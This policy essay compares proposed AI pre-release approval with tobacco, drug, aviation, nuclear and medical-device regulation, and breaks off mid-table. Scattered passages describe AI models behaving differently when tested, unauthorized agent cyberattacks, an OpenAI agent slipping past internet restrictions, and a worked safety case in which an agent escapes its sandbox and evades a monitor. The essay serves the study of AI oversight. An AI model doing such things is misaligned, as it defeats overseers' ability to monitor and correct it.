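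The FDA can measure some of a tobacco product's effects. When it authorized three Juul products in August 2026, it relied on studies in which between 28.4% and 49.3% of people using the menthol pod had stopped smoking completely after six weeks, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products* (2026). It weighed that against the product's appeal to young people.

The FDA used to require additional evidence for sweet flavours, showing that they helped smokers switch better than tobacco flavour did. In May 2026 it authorized fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time, although its memo reported no statistically significant difference between the flavours in this respect. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, quotes officials as saying that the maker, Glas, "did not have to demonstrate added adult benefit" because young people were unlikely to use the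 product. The FDA (2026) based that judgement on the device's lock, which requires buyers to verify their age with a government ID and stops the device from working when it is separated from the buyer's phone. The agency can withdraw the authorization if use among young people rises noticeably.

The Glas decision is a closer precedent for AI than anything in drug law. A developer could similarly argue that a model with dangerous abilities should go on sale because only verified customers can use those abilities. The argument would be much weaker for a model that anyone can download, since users can remove its safeguards. The decision may also be a warning about pressure on regulators. AP's *FDA announces its first OK of fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for adults* (2026) reports that the decision followed months of appeals to President Trump from the vaping industry.

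### Old cigarettes, new vapes

Congress let any tobacco product on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007 stay on the market without review. A newer product can avoid the new standard through the substantial equivalence route if its maker shows that it has the same characteristics as an older one, or that the differences raise no different questions of public health. Makers who had launched products since February 2007 and applied by March 2011 could keep selling them unless the FDA ruled against them. The agency issued its first decisions on this route in June 2013.

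Almost no product on sale in 2007 resembled e-cigarettes, so they had to go through the full review. The law therefore placed the lightest requirements on cigarettes, the deadliest product, and the heaviest on one that might replace them.

Exempting existing models from an AI law would do less lasting damage than exempting existing cigarettes did, because customers abandon most models within a year or two, while Marlboro is still on sale. A substantial equivalence rule would be more dangerous. If the regulator approved any model without a full review as long as it was at most 10% more capable than an approved one, ten 10% steps would produce a model about 2.6 times as capable as the first, and nobody would have examined the whole increase.

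The full review has been a bottleneck. By the September 2020 deadline for e-cigarettes already on sale, the FDA had applications for more than 6 million products, according to the Congressional Research Service. One company accounted for about 4.5 million of them, because each combination of flavour, strength and bottle size counted as a separate product. The FDA had authorized 34 e-cigarettes by January 2025 and 48 by late August 2026. Under President Biden, it refused more than a million applications for sweet flavours. Altria (2026), which is suing the agency, complains that the backlog is still in the millions and that the FDA issues decisions long after the 180-day legal deadline.

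Unlike the developers covered by the American AI Security Act, a tobacco company gains no right to sell when the FDA misses its deadline, though many sell anyway. Most American teenagers who vape use unauthorized flavours, which AP says are widely available in cheap disposable brands, typically imported from China. In May 2026 the FDA announced that it would generally not prioritize action against an unauthorized e-cigarette or nicotine pouch once it had accepted and filed the maker's application, though the product would remain illegal (National Law Review's *FDA's New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026) sets out the conditions). Health groups sued in July. *Public Health Groups, Pediatricians and Parents Sue FDA* (2026), from Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of the plaintiffs, says the same federal court had struck down a similar policy from 2017.

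An AI regulator would have far fewer applications to review, because the leading developers release perhaps a few dozen frontier models a year. But it could have the same trouble with products already in use, and a foreign model that anyone can download is even harder to seize than imported vapes.

### How much warning an applicant deserves

In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, decided in April 2025, the Supreme Court considered whether the FDA had misled applicants about the evidence it wanted. Two companies had applied to sell e-cigarette liquids in sweet flavours. The FDA had said in its guidance that it did not expect long-term studies. In 2021 it refused the applications because they lacked strong evidence that sweet flavours helped smokers more than tobacco flavour did. It didn't read the companies' plans for keeping the products away from children because, in its experience,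 such plans had not worked.

The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit called this a "regulatory switcheroo" (quoted in Howe, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*). The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the refusals were consistent enough with the FDA's guidance on scientific evidence, comparisons between flavours and types of device, and that the FDA could develop its standard by deciding applications. It sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether it mattered that the FDA had ignored the marketing plans. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld refusals of the same two companies' menthol products (Tobacco Reporter, *5th Circ. Backs FDA’s Block on Vape Marketing*, 2026).

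The justices left open whether the FDA should first have published its standard as a formal rule and invited comments. In August 2026, in a case brought by other companies, a Fifth Circuit panel held that it should have. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, the judges concluded that officials had set a fixed requirement for evidence internally and applied it without exception. But the FDA Law Blog describes another decision in which the same court called the comparison "a balancing test, not a ban" and required no formal rule.

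An AI regulator would face this dispute almost immediately, because nobody can yet specify what evidence would show that a model is safe. If officials publish detailed requirements early, they will probably choose some of the wrong tests. If they decide case by case, developers will accuse them of changing the requirements along the way, and a court may agree.

### The population standard applied to a chatbot

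Suppose a developer wants to release a new chatbot, and the harm in question is fraud. For every million people who use the chatbot already on sale, criminals among them commit 40 frauds a year that they could not have committed without it. The new one has better safeguards, which would reduce that figure to ten. Ten million people would switch to it, and another five million would use a chatbot for the first time. Switching would prevent 300 frauds a year and the first-time users would add 50, so the new chatbot would pass because there would be 250 fewer frauds a year overall.

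The population standard works well for AI models because it counts harm to people who don't use them. Most victims of fraud committed with a chatbot never use the chatbot themselves, so a regulator who considered only its users would miss them. Under this standard, a developer also gets credit for drawing people away from something worse, which it would not get if it simply had to prove its product safe.

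Suppose the new chatbot also has a small chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that injures a million people. If that chance is one in 1,000, the expected number of victims is 1,000 a year, and the chatbot fails even if a fraud counts as heavily as an injury. At one in 100,000, the expected number is ten, and it passes. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so the developer would lose under the tobacco law's burden of proof, as would the developer of almost any model that might plausibly contribute to a disaster. Officials who found that result absurd would have to guess the probability.

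Tobacco reviewers also have an easier comparison to make, because the benefits and harms they weigh are all effects on health. A chatbot's benefits include finished homework and working software, and a regulator would need some way to weigh those against harms such as the theft of someone's pension.

### The cigarettes that passed the test

In 1967 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a standard way to measure the tar in cigarette smoke. A machine took a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. A pad caught the particles, and technicians subtracted the water and nicotine to get the weight of tar. Companies put the results in their advertisements.

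Manufacturers then found they could lower the score by making tiny holes in the filter, which let in air to dilute each puff. The machine gripped the cigarette by its end and left the holes open, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers. Smokers also puffed harder or more often when the smoke was thin, to get their usual dose of nicotine.

A cigarette without holes in its filter might score 12 milligrams of tar on a smoking machine. If holes made each puff half air, the machine would read 6 milligrams. A smoker of this "light" cigarette who blocked enough holes to cut the air to a quarter of each puff, and took 50-millilitre puffs instead of the machine's 35, would get 12 × 0.75 × 50/35, or nearly 13 milligrams from the same number of puffs, slightly more than the machine measured in the ordinary cigarette.

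The Federal Trade Commission knew that people didn't smoke like its testing machine. It said in 1967 that the test was meant to compare cigarettes under identical conditions. But smokers compensated most on the cigarettes with the lowest scores, so the scores misled them even about which brands were worse. Some designs made this almost inevitable. Brown & Williamson advertised its Barclay brand at 1 milligram of tar, but the commission concluded in the early 1980s that smokers were probably getting between 3 and 7.

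Researchers found the error by testing smokers. In 1983 a team led by Neal Benowitz measured cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in smokers' blood and found that those who smoked low-yield brands took in no less nicotine than others. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute reviewed the evidence in Monograph 13, *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar and Nicotine*. It concluded that the official figures gave smokers no meaningful information about how much tar they would receive, and that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had not clearly benefited public health. Many people had switched to light cigarettes out of concern for their health, and some might otherwise have quit. The commission withdrew its support for the test in 2008, and the 2009 law restricted words like "light" and "mild".

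Testing an AI model with a fixed set of questions can lead to the same mistake. A model may refuse every dangerous request on the tester's list, then comply when a user keeps rewording one or connects the model to better tools. Developers can tune a model to the questions, much as Brown & Williamson designed a filter that did well on the smoking machine. A test's name can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues cite research that found many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general ability. Unlike cigarettes, some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

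Better laboratory tests would help, but the cotinine study suggests looking at actual use as well. For most AI models, the record of actual use is stored on the developer's own computers. A testing law that gave officials no access to it would leave them relying on laboratory tests alone, as the Federal Trade Commission did in 1967.

### Which AI risks resemble smoking

Cigarettes kill people who use them exactly as the maker intends. The deaths come slowly and can be counted, and there is little benefit to weigh against the harm. The main harms people fear from AI share these features to very different degrees.

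| Feature of smoking | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control | Harm to chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm comes from intended use | No | Partly | Yes |
| Harm builds up slowly | Probably not | Unknown | Often |
| Researchers can count the victims | Only for lesser crimes | Only for minor incidents | Yes, though the cause is hard to establish |
| Little benefit to set against the harm | No | No | Varies by user |

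Catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with an engineered virus, is almost the opposite of smoking. One customer in a hundred million might do the damage, the victims would mostly be strangers, and the same knowledge of biology helps people develop vaccines. Officials don't need to wait for such an attack before acting. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. But that kind of prediction comes from physics and engineering, and tobacco epidemiology can't contribute to it.

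Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot correct or stop it. Like the harm from smoking, it can result from ordinary use, without any criminal involvement. Minor cases have already occurred, including the unauthorized cyberattacks mentioned in the first section. Even a long period without a major case would be weak evidence that one will not happen. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that killed its crew, and that those successes helped make engineers complacent.

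The tobacco comparison works best when chatbots harm people through conversation. The product is working as designed, the damage can build up over months, and the company holds the evidence. Parents of teenagers who killed themselves have sued OpenAI and Character.AI. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which came to more than a million people a week.

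OpenAI published that estimate voluntarily, which no cigarette maker of the 1950s would have done. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already desperate, and some of them may find it helps. Epidemiologists needed decades to rule out similar explanations for the link between smoking and lung cancer, partly because they could not ethically assign people to smoke. A chatbot company can get an answer much faster by randomly giving some users a version that discourages very long conversations, then comparing how they and other users are doing six months later. No federal law currently requires a company to run that experiment, or to publish the result if it does.

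## The case for engineering-style assurance

The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Trials showed that patients improved, and drug law doesn't require an explanation of why. Aircraft makers can't rely on trials in the same way, because they can't measure a new airliner's crash rate by flying passengers on it before it is approved. They have to explain to a regulator why the aircraft is safe, system by system, and revise the explanation when they change the design.

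Supporters of engineering assurance want AI developers to do the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) treats nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI, because the damage from one accident could exceed anything the industry could pay for. Medical devices are also comparable, since their makers often update the software after sale, as AI developers do with models. The difficulty is that nobody can yet explain a large AI model the way an engineer can explain a hydraulic pump. In that respect a model is more like lithium, a drug whose mechanism is still not fully understood.

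### Certifying an airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects manufacturers to list the ways an aircraft's systems could fail and to rank those failures by how severe their effects would be. Failures with more severe effects must be less likely to occur.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No strict limit |
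| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

A single fault must never be enough to cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough arithmetic. Judging from past records, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them. Nobody can fly a billion hours of tests, so engineers calculate the rate from the measured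 failure rates of individual parts.

That calculation doesn't work for software, which never wears out. A software fault is a design mistake that is present from the first flight and causes harm when particular conditions occur. The FAA therefore accepts evidence about how the manufacturer wrote the software, usually under an industry standard called DO-178C. Where a fault could be catastrophic, the standard sets 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must check many of them. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. Testers must also show that each condition in a decision can affect the result on its own. If the software should push the nose down when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high, they must show that changing any one of those conditions changes the result.

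No developer could trace a frontier model in this way. Training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and none of them corresponds to a written requirement. A regulator could still borrow the practice of keeping records, such as who tested which version and what changed afterwards. Kierans and colleagues argue that such rules helped aviation to innovate by making liability more predictable. That may be true for established companies, but the cost of certifying a new design also gave Boeing a reason to keep amending one from the 1960s.

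### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 under an amended version of a certificate from 1967. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, it responded to false readings as its specification required, repeatedly pushing the nose down, and two crashes killed 346 people.

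Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", so the rule against single faults did not apply. When it chose this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within about four seconds. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee describes a 2012 Boeing simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later let MCAS move the tail about four times as far, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change.

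Several of the Boeing employees who knew about the simulator session were working on the FAA's behalf. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorizes manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. An international panel of regulators found in 2019 that an FAA office of 45 people oversaw about 1,500 people doing this work at Boeing. The House committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorized employees who answered reported undue pressure. The committee also found cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts.

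Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. Since December 2020, the FAA has had to approve the individual employees who perform delegated checks, and it can't delegate checks on a critical feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Defenders of the system can also point out that no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025.

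An AI regulator would probably have to delegate even more than the FAA does, because the developers employ most of the people who understand the models. The MAX inquiries suggest that the regulator should still review assumptions about human reactions itself. The fatal mistake was in the severity rating, which depended on a guess about how quickly pilots would step in. AI developers make a similar guess when they count on staff to notice a misbehaving agent and stop it. Officials who can't check a developer's code can still ask for evidence that its staff will be fast enough.

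### Reactors and cars

Nuclear engineers calculate the chance of an accident with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start one, follow each event through the safeguards that might fail, and multiply the probabilities.

Suppose a reactor loses its outside power once in 20 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all power is 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50, or one in 50,000 a year. That comfortably meets the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. But suppose a flood that comes once in 1,000 years would knock out the power line and both generators together. The real risk is then more than fifty times the calculated one, and the reactor no longer meets the benchmark.

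Something like this happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of unwelcome knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the accident. A risk assessment covers only the events someone lists, and the operator has reasons to leave some out.

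Companies that want to license a new American reactor design must submit one of these assessments, but the commission doesn't decide on the total risk alone. The ranking of weak points is often more useful. The first large American study, in 1975, found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve, and the operators made it worse by misreading their instruments.

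A car maker does not have to give the government such an analysis. Under self-certification it has to meet the written standards, and no federal standard specifies how well driver-assistance software must keep the driver's attention on the road. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update, and four months later the agency opened another inquiry into whether the update worked. A two-year delay may be tolerable when each failure is one crash and the maker can update every car remotely, but it would be much harder to defend for a failure that could injure thousands of people at once.

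### Medical devices and their updates

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. The maker of a class II device, such as an infusion pump, usually applies for clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker of a class III device, such as a pacemaker or heart valve, generally has to prove that the device itself is safe and effective.

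With some devices, the small differences between one clearance and the next have added up over decades. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of a metal hip implant made by DePuy through 95 earlier devices and more than fifty years. DePuy had sold the implant in the United States without a clinical trial, and recalled it worldwide in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. AI devices have also been recalled. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of about 1,000 of them, in which most of the recalled devices from public companies had never been clinically tested. Many of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

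The device rules are more original in how they handle updates. A significant change to a device normally needs a new application, which would be impractical for software that improves every few months. To avoid this, the maker can agree a predetermined change control plan with the FDA, setting out what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what result counts as a pass. A company whose software spots strokes on brain scans might agree that it can retrain the software on scans from new hospitals, as long as it still finds 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. It could then release any update that passed, but would need to apply again before the software started looking for tumours. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before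 Congress authorized them.

A plan like this could cover some changes to a frontier model, such as making it refuse more requests. It suits a new round of training less well, because a developer can't always predict what the model will be able to do afterwards, and the plan would then omit the most important change.

### Testing AI as hospitals test doctors

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use the kind of AI that produces text or images. The agency says the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and that it doesn't address whether new legal powers would be needed. MedTech Dive reported the following month that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

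The paper proposes rating each function of a device by how much the software does by itself and how bad the consequences would be if its output were wrong. An account on the legal site Mondaq lists four levels of autonomy, in which the software gives information, directs someone to act, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. A heart disease risk score is only information, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs the patient to act. Software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both are supervised the same way.

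FDA officials doubt that they can test generative AI devices by sampling inputs and outputs, as they do with simpler software, because the range of both may be too large. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes their alternative, an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". The device would first be tested on benchmarks, much as a doctor sits exams. The maker would then confirm its performance in conditions closer to practice, which could mean running it silently alongside doctors or having trained actors present it with symptoms. The riskiest uses might need a randomized trial. The maker would test the finished product rather than the general-purpose model inside it.

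The comparison with doctors is helpful, but it overstates how much a test can show about an AI model. A medical exam can sample a small part of medicine because examiners know from long experience what candidates who pass can do. A doctor who can manage a complicated pregnancy can almost certainly read a thermometer. AI models sometimes fail at easy tasks after succeeding at hard ones, so an examiner can infer less from a pass about tasks that weren't tested.

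The most important idea in the paper, which the FDA is considering, is to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the agency can rely more on monitoring after sale (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). The maker might, for example, repeat the benchmarks at intervals and have clinicians review samples of real cases. This makes sense for a product that changes, but patients bear the extra uncertainty in the meantime. It also depends on companies doing the monitoring once they have permission to sell, and the drug makers' unfinished studies are a bad precedent. Hospitals are unlikely to fill the gap. In comments on an earlier FDA request, reported by MedTech Dive, hospitals and medical groups said that monitoring should be the manufacturers' job and that many hospitals lacked the resources for it.

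The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the two axes in principle but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It warns that if a small step across the grid brings much heavier duties, makers will design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. It also objects to the word "competency" because it implies that a device has the general competence of a doctor, and would rather test whether the device performs particular tasks. The law firm Covington notes that the paper does not link the grid to the three device classes or specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

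Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sees less novelty, arguing that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are new names for checks that device makers already do. The FDA has also suggested before that it could accept less certainty before sale in exchange for data afterwards, but it has been reluctant to do so in practice. Lenz's best criticism is that the paper doesn't explain how makers should write the design requirements that the pass marks will be based on.

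That criticism applies with more force to a frontier model. A device maker can start from a disease and a type of patient, while a chatbot's developer has to start from anything customers might type. Testing the finished product, as the FDA chose to do, wouldn't help much either, because if a model can give useful instructions for making a pathogen, so can every product built on it, unless safeguards prevent it.

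### Making a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument for safety, meant for systems that no fixed list of tests can cover. British regulators had long asked for safety cases at nuclear sites, and they extended the duty to offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each case to a given context. This matters for AI because a developer may have a good case for letting fifty of its own researchers use a model under supervision but no case for letting the public download it.

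In a 2024 paper, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen applied the idea to advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model can't cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that the model can be trusted not to try, or that other AI systems already shown to be trustworthy judge it safe. Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, began working on safety cases the same year. Its researchers helped write a template for arguing that a model can't help much with a cyberattack, because it fails at tasks easier than a real attack.

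The easiest safety argument to make is that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, but it is also the first that will stop being true as models become more capable. In 2024, Anthropic sketched hypothetical safety cases for a model whose developer could no longer rule out that it was able to cause a catastrophe or that it would deliberately do badly on tests. Such a developer has to argue either that its controls would prevent a catastrophe or that the model can be trusted not to cause one.

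Suppose a developer wants to continue training an agent that can break into computers. The developer's main claim is that the training run will not cause serious harm outside the company, and it supports this with four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach the internet from its sandbox, the sealed-off computers where it trains | Other strong models tried to escape for three weeks and failed | The agent finds a gap that they missed |
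| If it does get out, a monitor will notice and pause the run before any harm | The monitor caught 990 of 1,000 staged escapes | Real escapes look different from staged ones |
| Staff will keep the run paused until they understand the alarm | Drills at night and at weekends | False alarms have taught them to click "resume" |
| The sandbox and the monitor won't fail together | Different teams built them | One ability of the agent defeats both |

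The developer estimates that an agent will escape the sandbox in one run in 1,000. The monitor misses one escape in 100, so the chance of an undetected escape seems to be one in 100,000. That multiplication assumes the two safeguards fail independently, which is the fourth sub-claim and the one most likely to be wrong. An agent that can find a gap in the sandbox is also more likely than most to be able to hide its actions from the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the escapes by such agents, the risk is one in 2,000, fifty times higher. The developer has made the same mistake as the engineers who forgot about the flood, and having different teams build the safeguards is hardly evidence that they will fail independently.

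This example also shows why supporters like the format. A developer could publish separate results for the sandbox and the monitor that both look impressive. If it has to write down every step, readers can see that the argument needs a fourth claim and that the evidence for it is weak. The developer also doesn't have to explain how the model works internally, since most of the argument is about the computers and people around it. However, the argument gets weaker as the agent gets better at defeating those safeguards.

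OpenAI has started to use safety cases at roughly this point in development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company argued that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the proposed safeguards, including tamper-proof records of what agents do and an alert that automatically pauses a run. The guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

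They were already needed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi reports that an OpenAI agent had slipped through a gap in the company's internet restrictions that month and queried a public chatbot. The blogger doubts that the plan would be enough, but thinks it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried out all of it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. For now, OpenAI both writes the safety cases and decides whether they are good enough, though an internal advisory group may review its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)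 reports that the company's leaders also proposed that developers should prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability, but left open how this would be enforced.

### Paying someone to break the argument

A company that writes a safety case knows the conclusion before it starts. It has already paid for the model, and its engineers will naturally look for evidence that supports the release. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and other critics of safety cases think that this bias is built into the method, and that safety analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe.

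In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for more than thirty years, and had treated the safety case as a paper exercise. BAE had left over 40% of the hazards unresolved and had not made this clear to its customer.

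The usual reply is that independent reviewers should be paid to find flaws in the developer's argument. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a regulator should hear a "risk case" against the system alongside the developer's safety case. A reviewer of the training run described above could build an agent that was good at both escaping and hiding, then measure how often the monitor caught it. If the monitor missed half of the attempts, the safety case would fail before the run went any further.

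But the Nimrod had an independent reviewer too. The Ministry of Defence relied on a company called QinetiQ, which signed off on BAE's work without reading the reports. QinetiQ was independent, but it had no particular reason to find faults. An AI regulator could give reviewers a reason by choosing them itself, charging the developer for their work, and paying them a bonus for every serious flaw they find, with officials deciding what counts as serious. It would still have trouble finding reviewers, because few people outside the leading developers know enough to challenge a safety argument, and many of those who do may hope to work for one of those developers.

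## The case against requiring permission to release

While reviewers look for flaws in a developer's argument, nobody outside the company can use the model. Opponents of a permission rule think this delay does harm that supporters overlook, and their main evidence comes from the FDA.

### Drugs that came late

Beta blockers treat high blood pressure and other heart conditions. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the FDA approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europeans could buy it, and did not approve it for its most important uses until years later. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

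William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist who popularized the term "drug lag" in the 1970s, thought that practolol, a beta blocker sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Then British doctors found that practolol damaged some patients' eyes and scarred the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Americans mostly escaped those injuries because their regulator was slow. The injuries don't prove Wardell wrong, since a drug that injures hundreds of people can still save thousands.

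In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the whole cost of the 1962 law that required proof of effectiveness. He predicted from the market's earlier growth that, without the law, companies would have kept introducing about 40 new drugs a year. They introduced about 16. He estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and subtracted the money the law saved them by keeping useless drugs off the market. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

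The law caused only part of the drop that Peltzman blamed on it. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and thalidomide had made companies everywhere more cautious. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until the 1970s. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. On those figures, the American rules roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug, and something else caused the rest of the decline. David Dranove and David Meltzer added in 1994 that important drugs reached the market sooner than minor ones, so a simple count of late drugs exaggerates the harm.

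The best evidence for faster approval comes from a 1992 law that charged drug companies fees so the FDA could hire more reviewers. Approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the change saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. The same year, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before the FDA's new review deadlines were more likely to need withdrawal or strong new warnings.

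Opponents are right that delays in approving drugs have killed people. But Congress removed much of the delay by paying for reviewers, without taking away the FDA's power to reject drugs.

### Why officials prefer to wait

Regulators are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful product than for holding back a helpful one, so they have a strong incentive to ask for more studies. When an approved drug hurts people, their doctors and lawyers can identify the cause, but people who die waiting for a drug often never hear of it. The essay on beta blockers calls them an "invisible graveyard". Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count.

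Patients have sometimes succeeded in pushing regulators to be less cautious. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency loosened its rules for life-threatening diseases. The protesters could push for this because they knew which drugs they were waiting for.

AI companies would be even better organized. A developer whose model is stuck in review knows what each day of delay costs and can afford lobbyists, while a fraud victim may never learn that the criminal used a chatbot. When the harms at issue are everyday ones, an AI regulator might therefore feel more pressure to approve a model than to refuse it. After a mass-casualty attack, the pressure would reverse, and officials might refuse almost every model.

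### Ten years for a drug, one for a model

A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while AI models are often released and replaced in 10 to 15 months, according to the essay. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a May 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro adds that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft.

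These figures are a little unfair to regulators, because companies spend most of a drug's 10 to 15 years on research and trials. But even a short review matters for a product with a short life. A drug with 12 years of patent left loses about 7% of that time to a ten-month review. A model that rivals will overtake in a year loses a sixth of that year to a two-month review, the longest that the American AI Security Act would allow. In a 2023 essay for the Federalist Society, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson also objected that developers change their systems weekly or even daily, so auditors would often finish work on a version that no longer existed.

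The people waiting for a model's release would include those who defend computers. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic reports that its Mythos model needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows. A defender with such a model could find flaws before criminals do. Castro thinks the underlying problem is badly written and unpatched software, and would rather fix that software than hold back the tools. He would also give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with their developers. A permission rule could partly meet this objection by giving defenders access to a model first.

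Castro also expects other countries to keep producing frontier models, some of which anyone will be able to download. The rule would then burden American companies, while determined criminals could avoid it by using foreign models. The strength of this objection depends on how far those models trail American ones. If they are six months behind, delaying an American release gives defenders up to six months to prepare, but if they are level, the delay gives defenders no extra time.

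In remarks carried by the advocacy group Encode, Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that many of the most concerning risks come from how companies use models internally. A barrier to release would not address those risks, and it would lengthen the period in which only the company can study the model. This is one reason some scholars would rather regulate developers than individual models.

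### A worked decision

Suppose a government is considering a compulsory two-month review of every frontier model. In this example, which uses invented figures, a harmless model that fails by mistake waits another six months, and a developer can fix a dangerous one at little cost.

| Input | Invented value | Review stops being worthwhile if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 2% | below about 1% |
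| Chance that review catches the danger | 50% | below about 26% |
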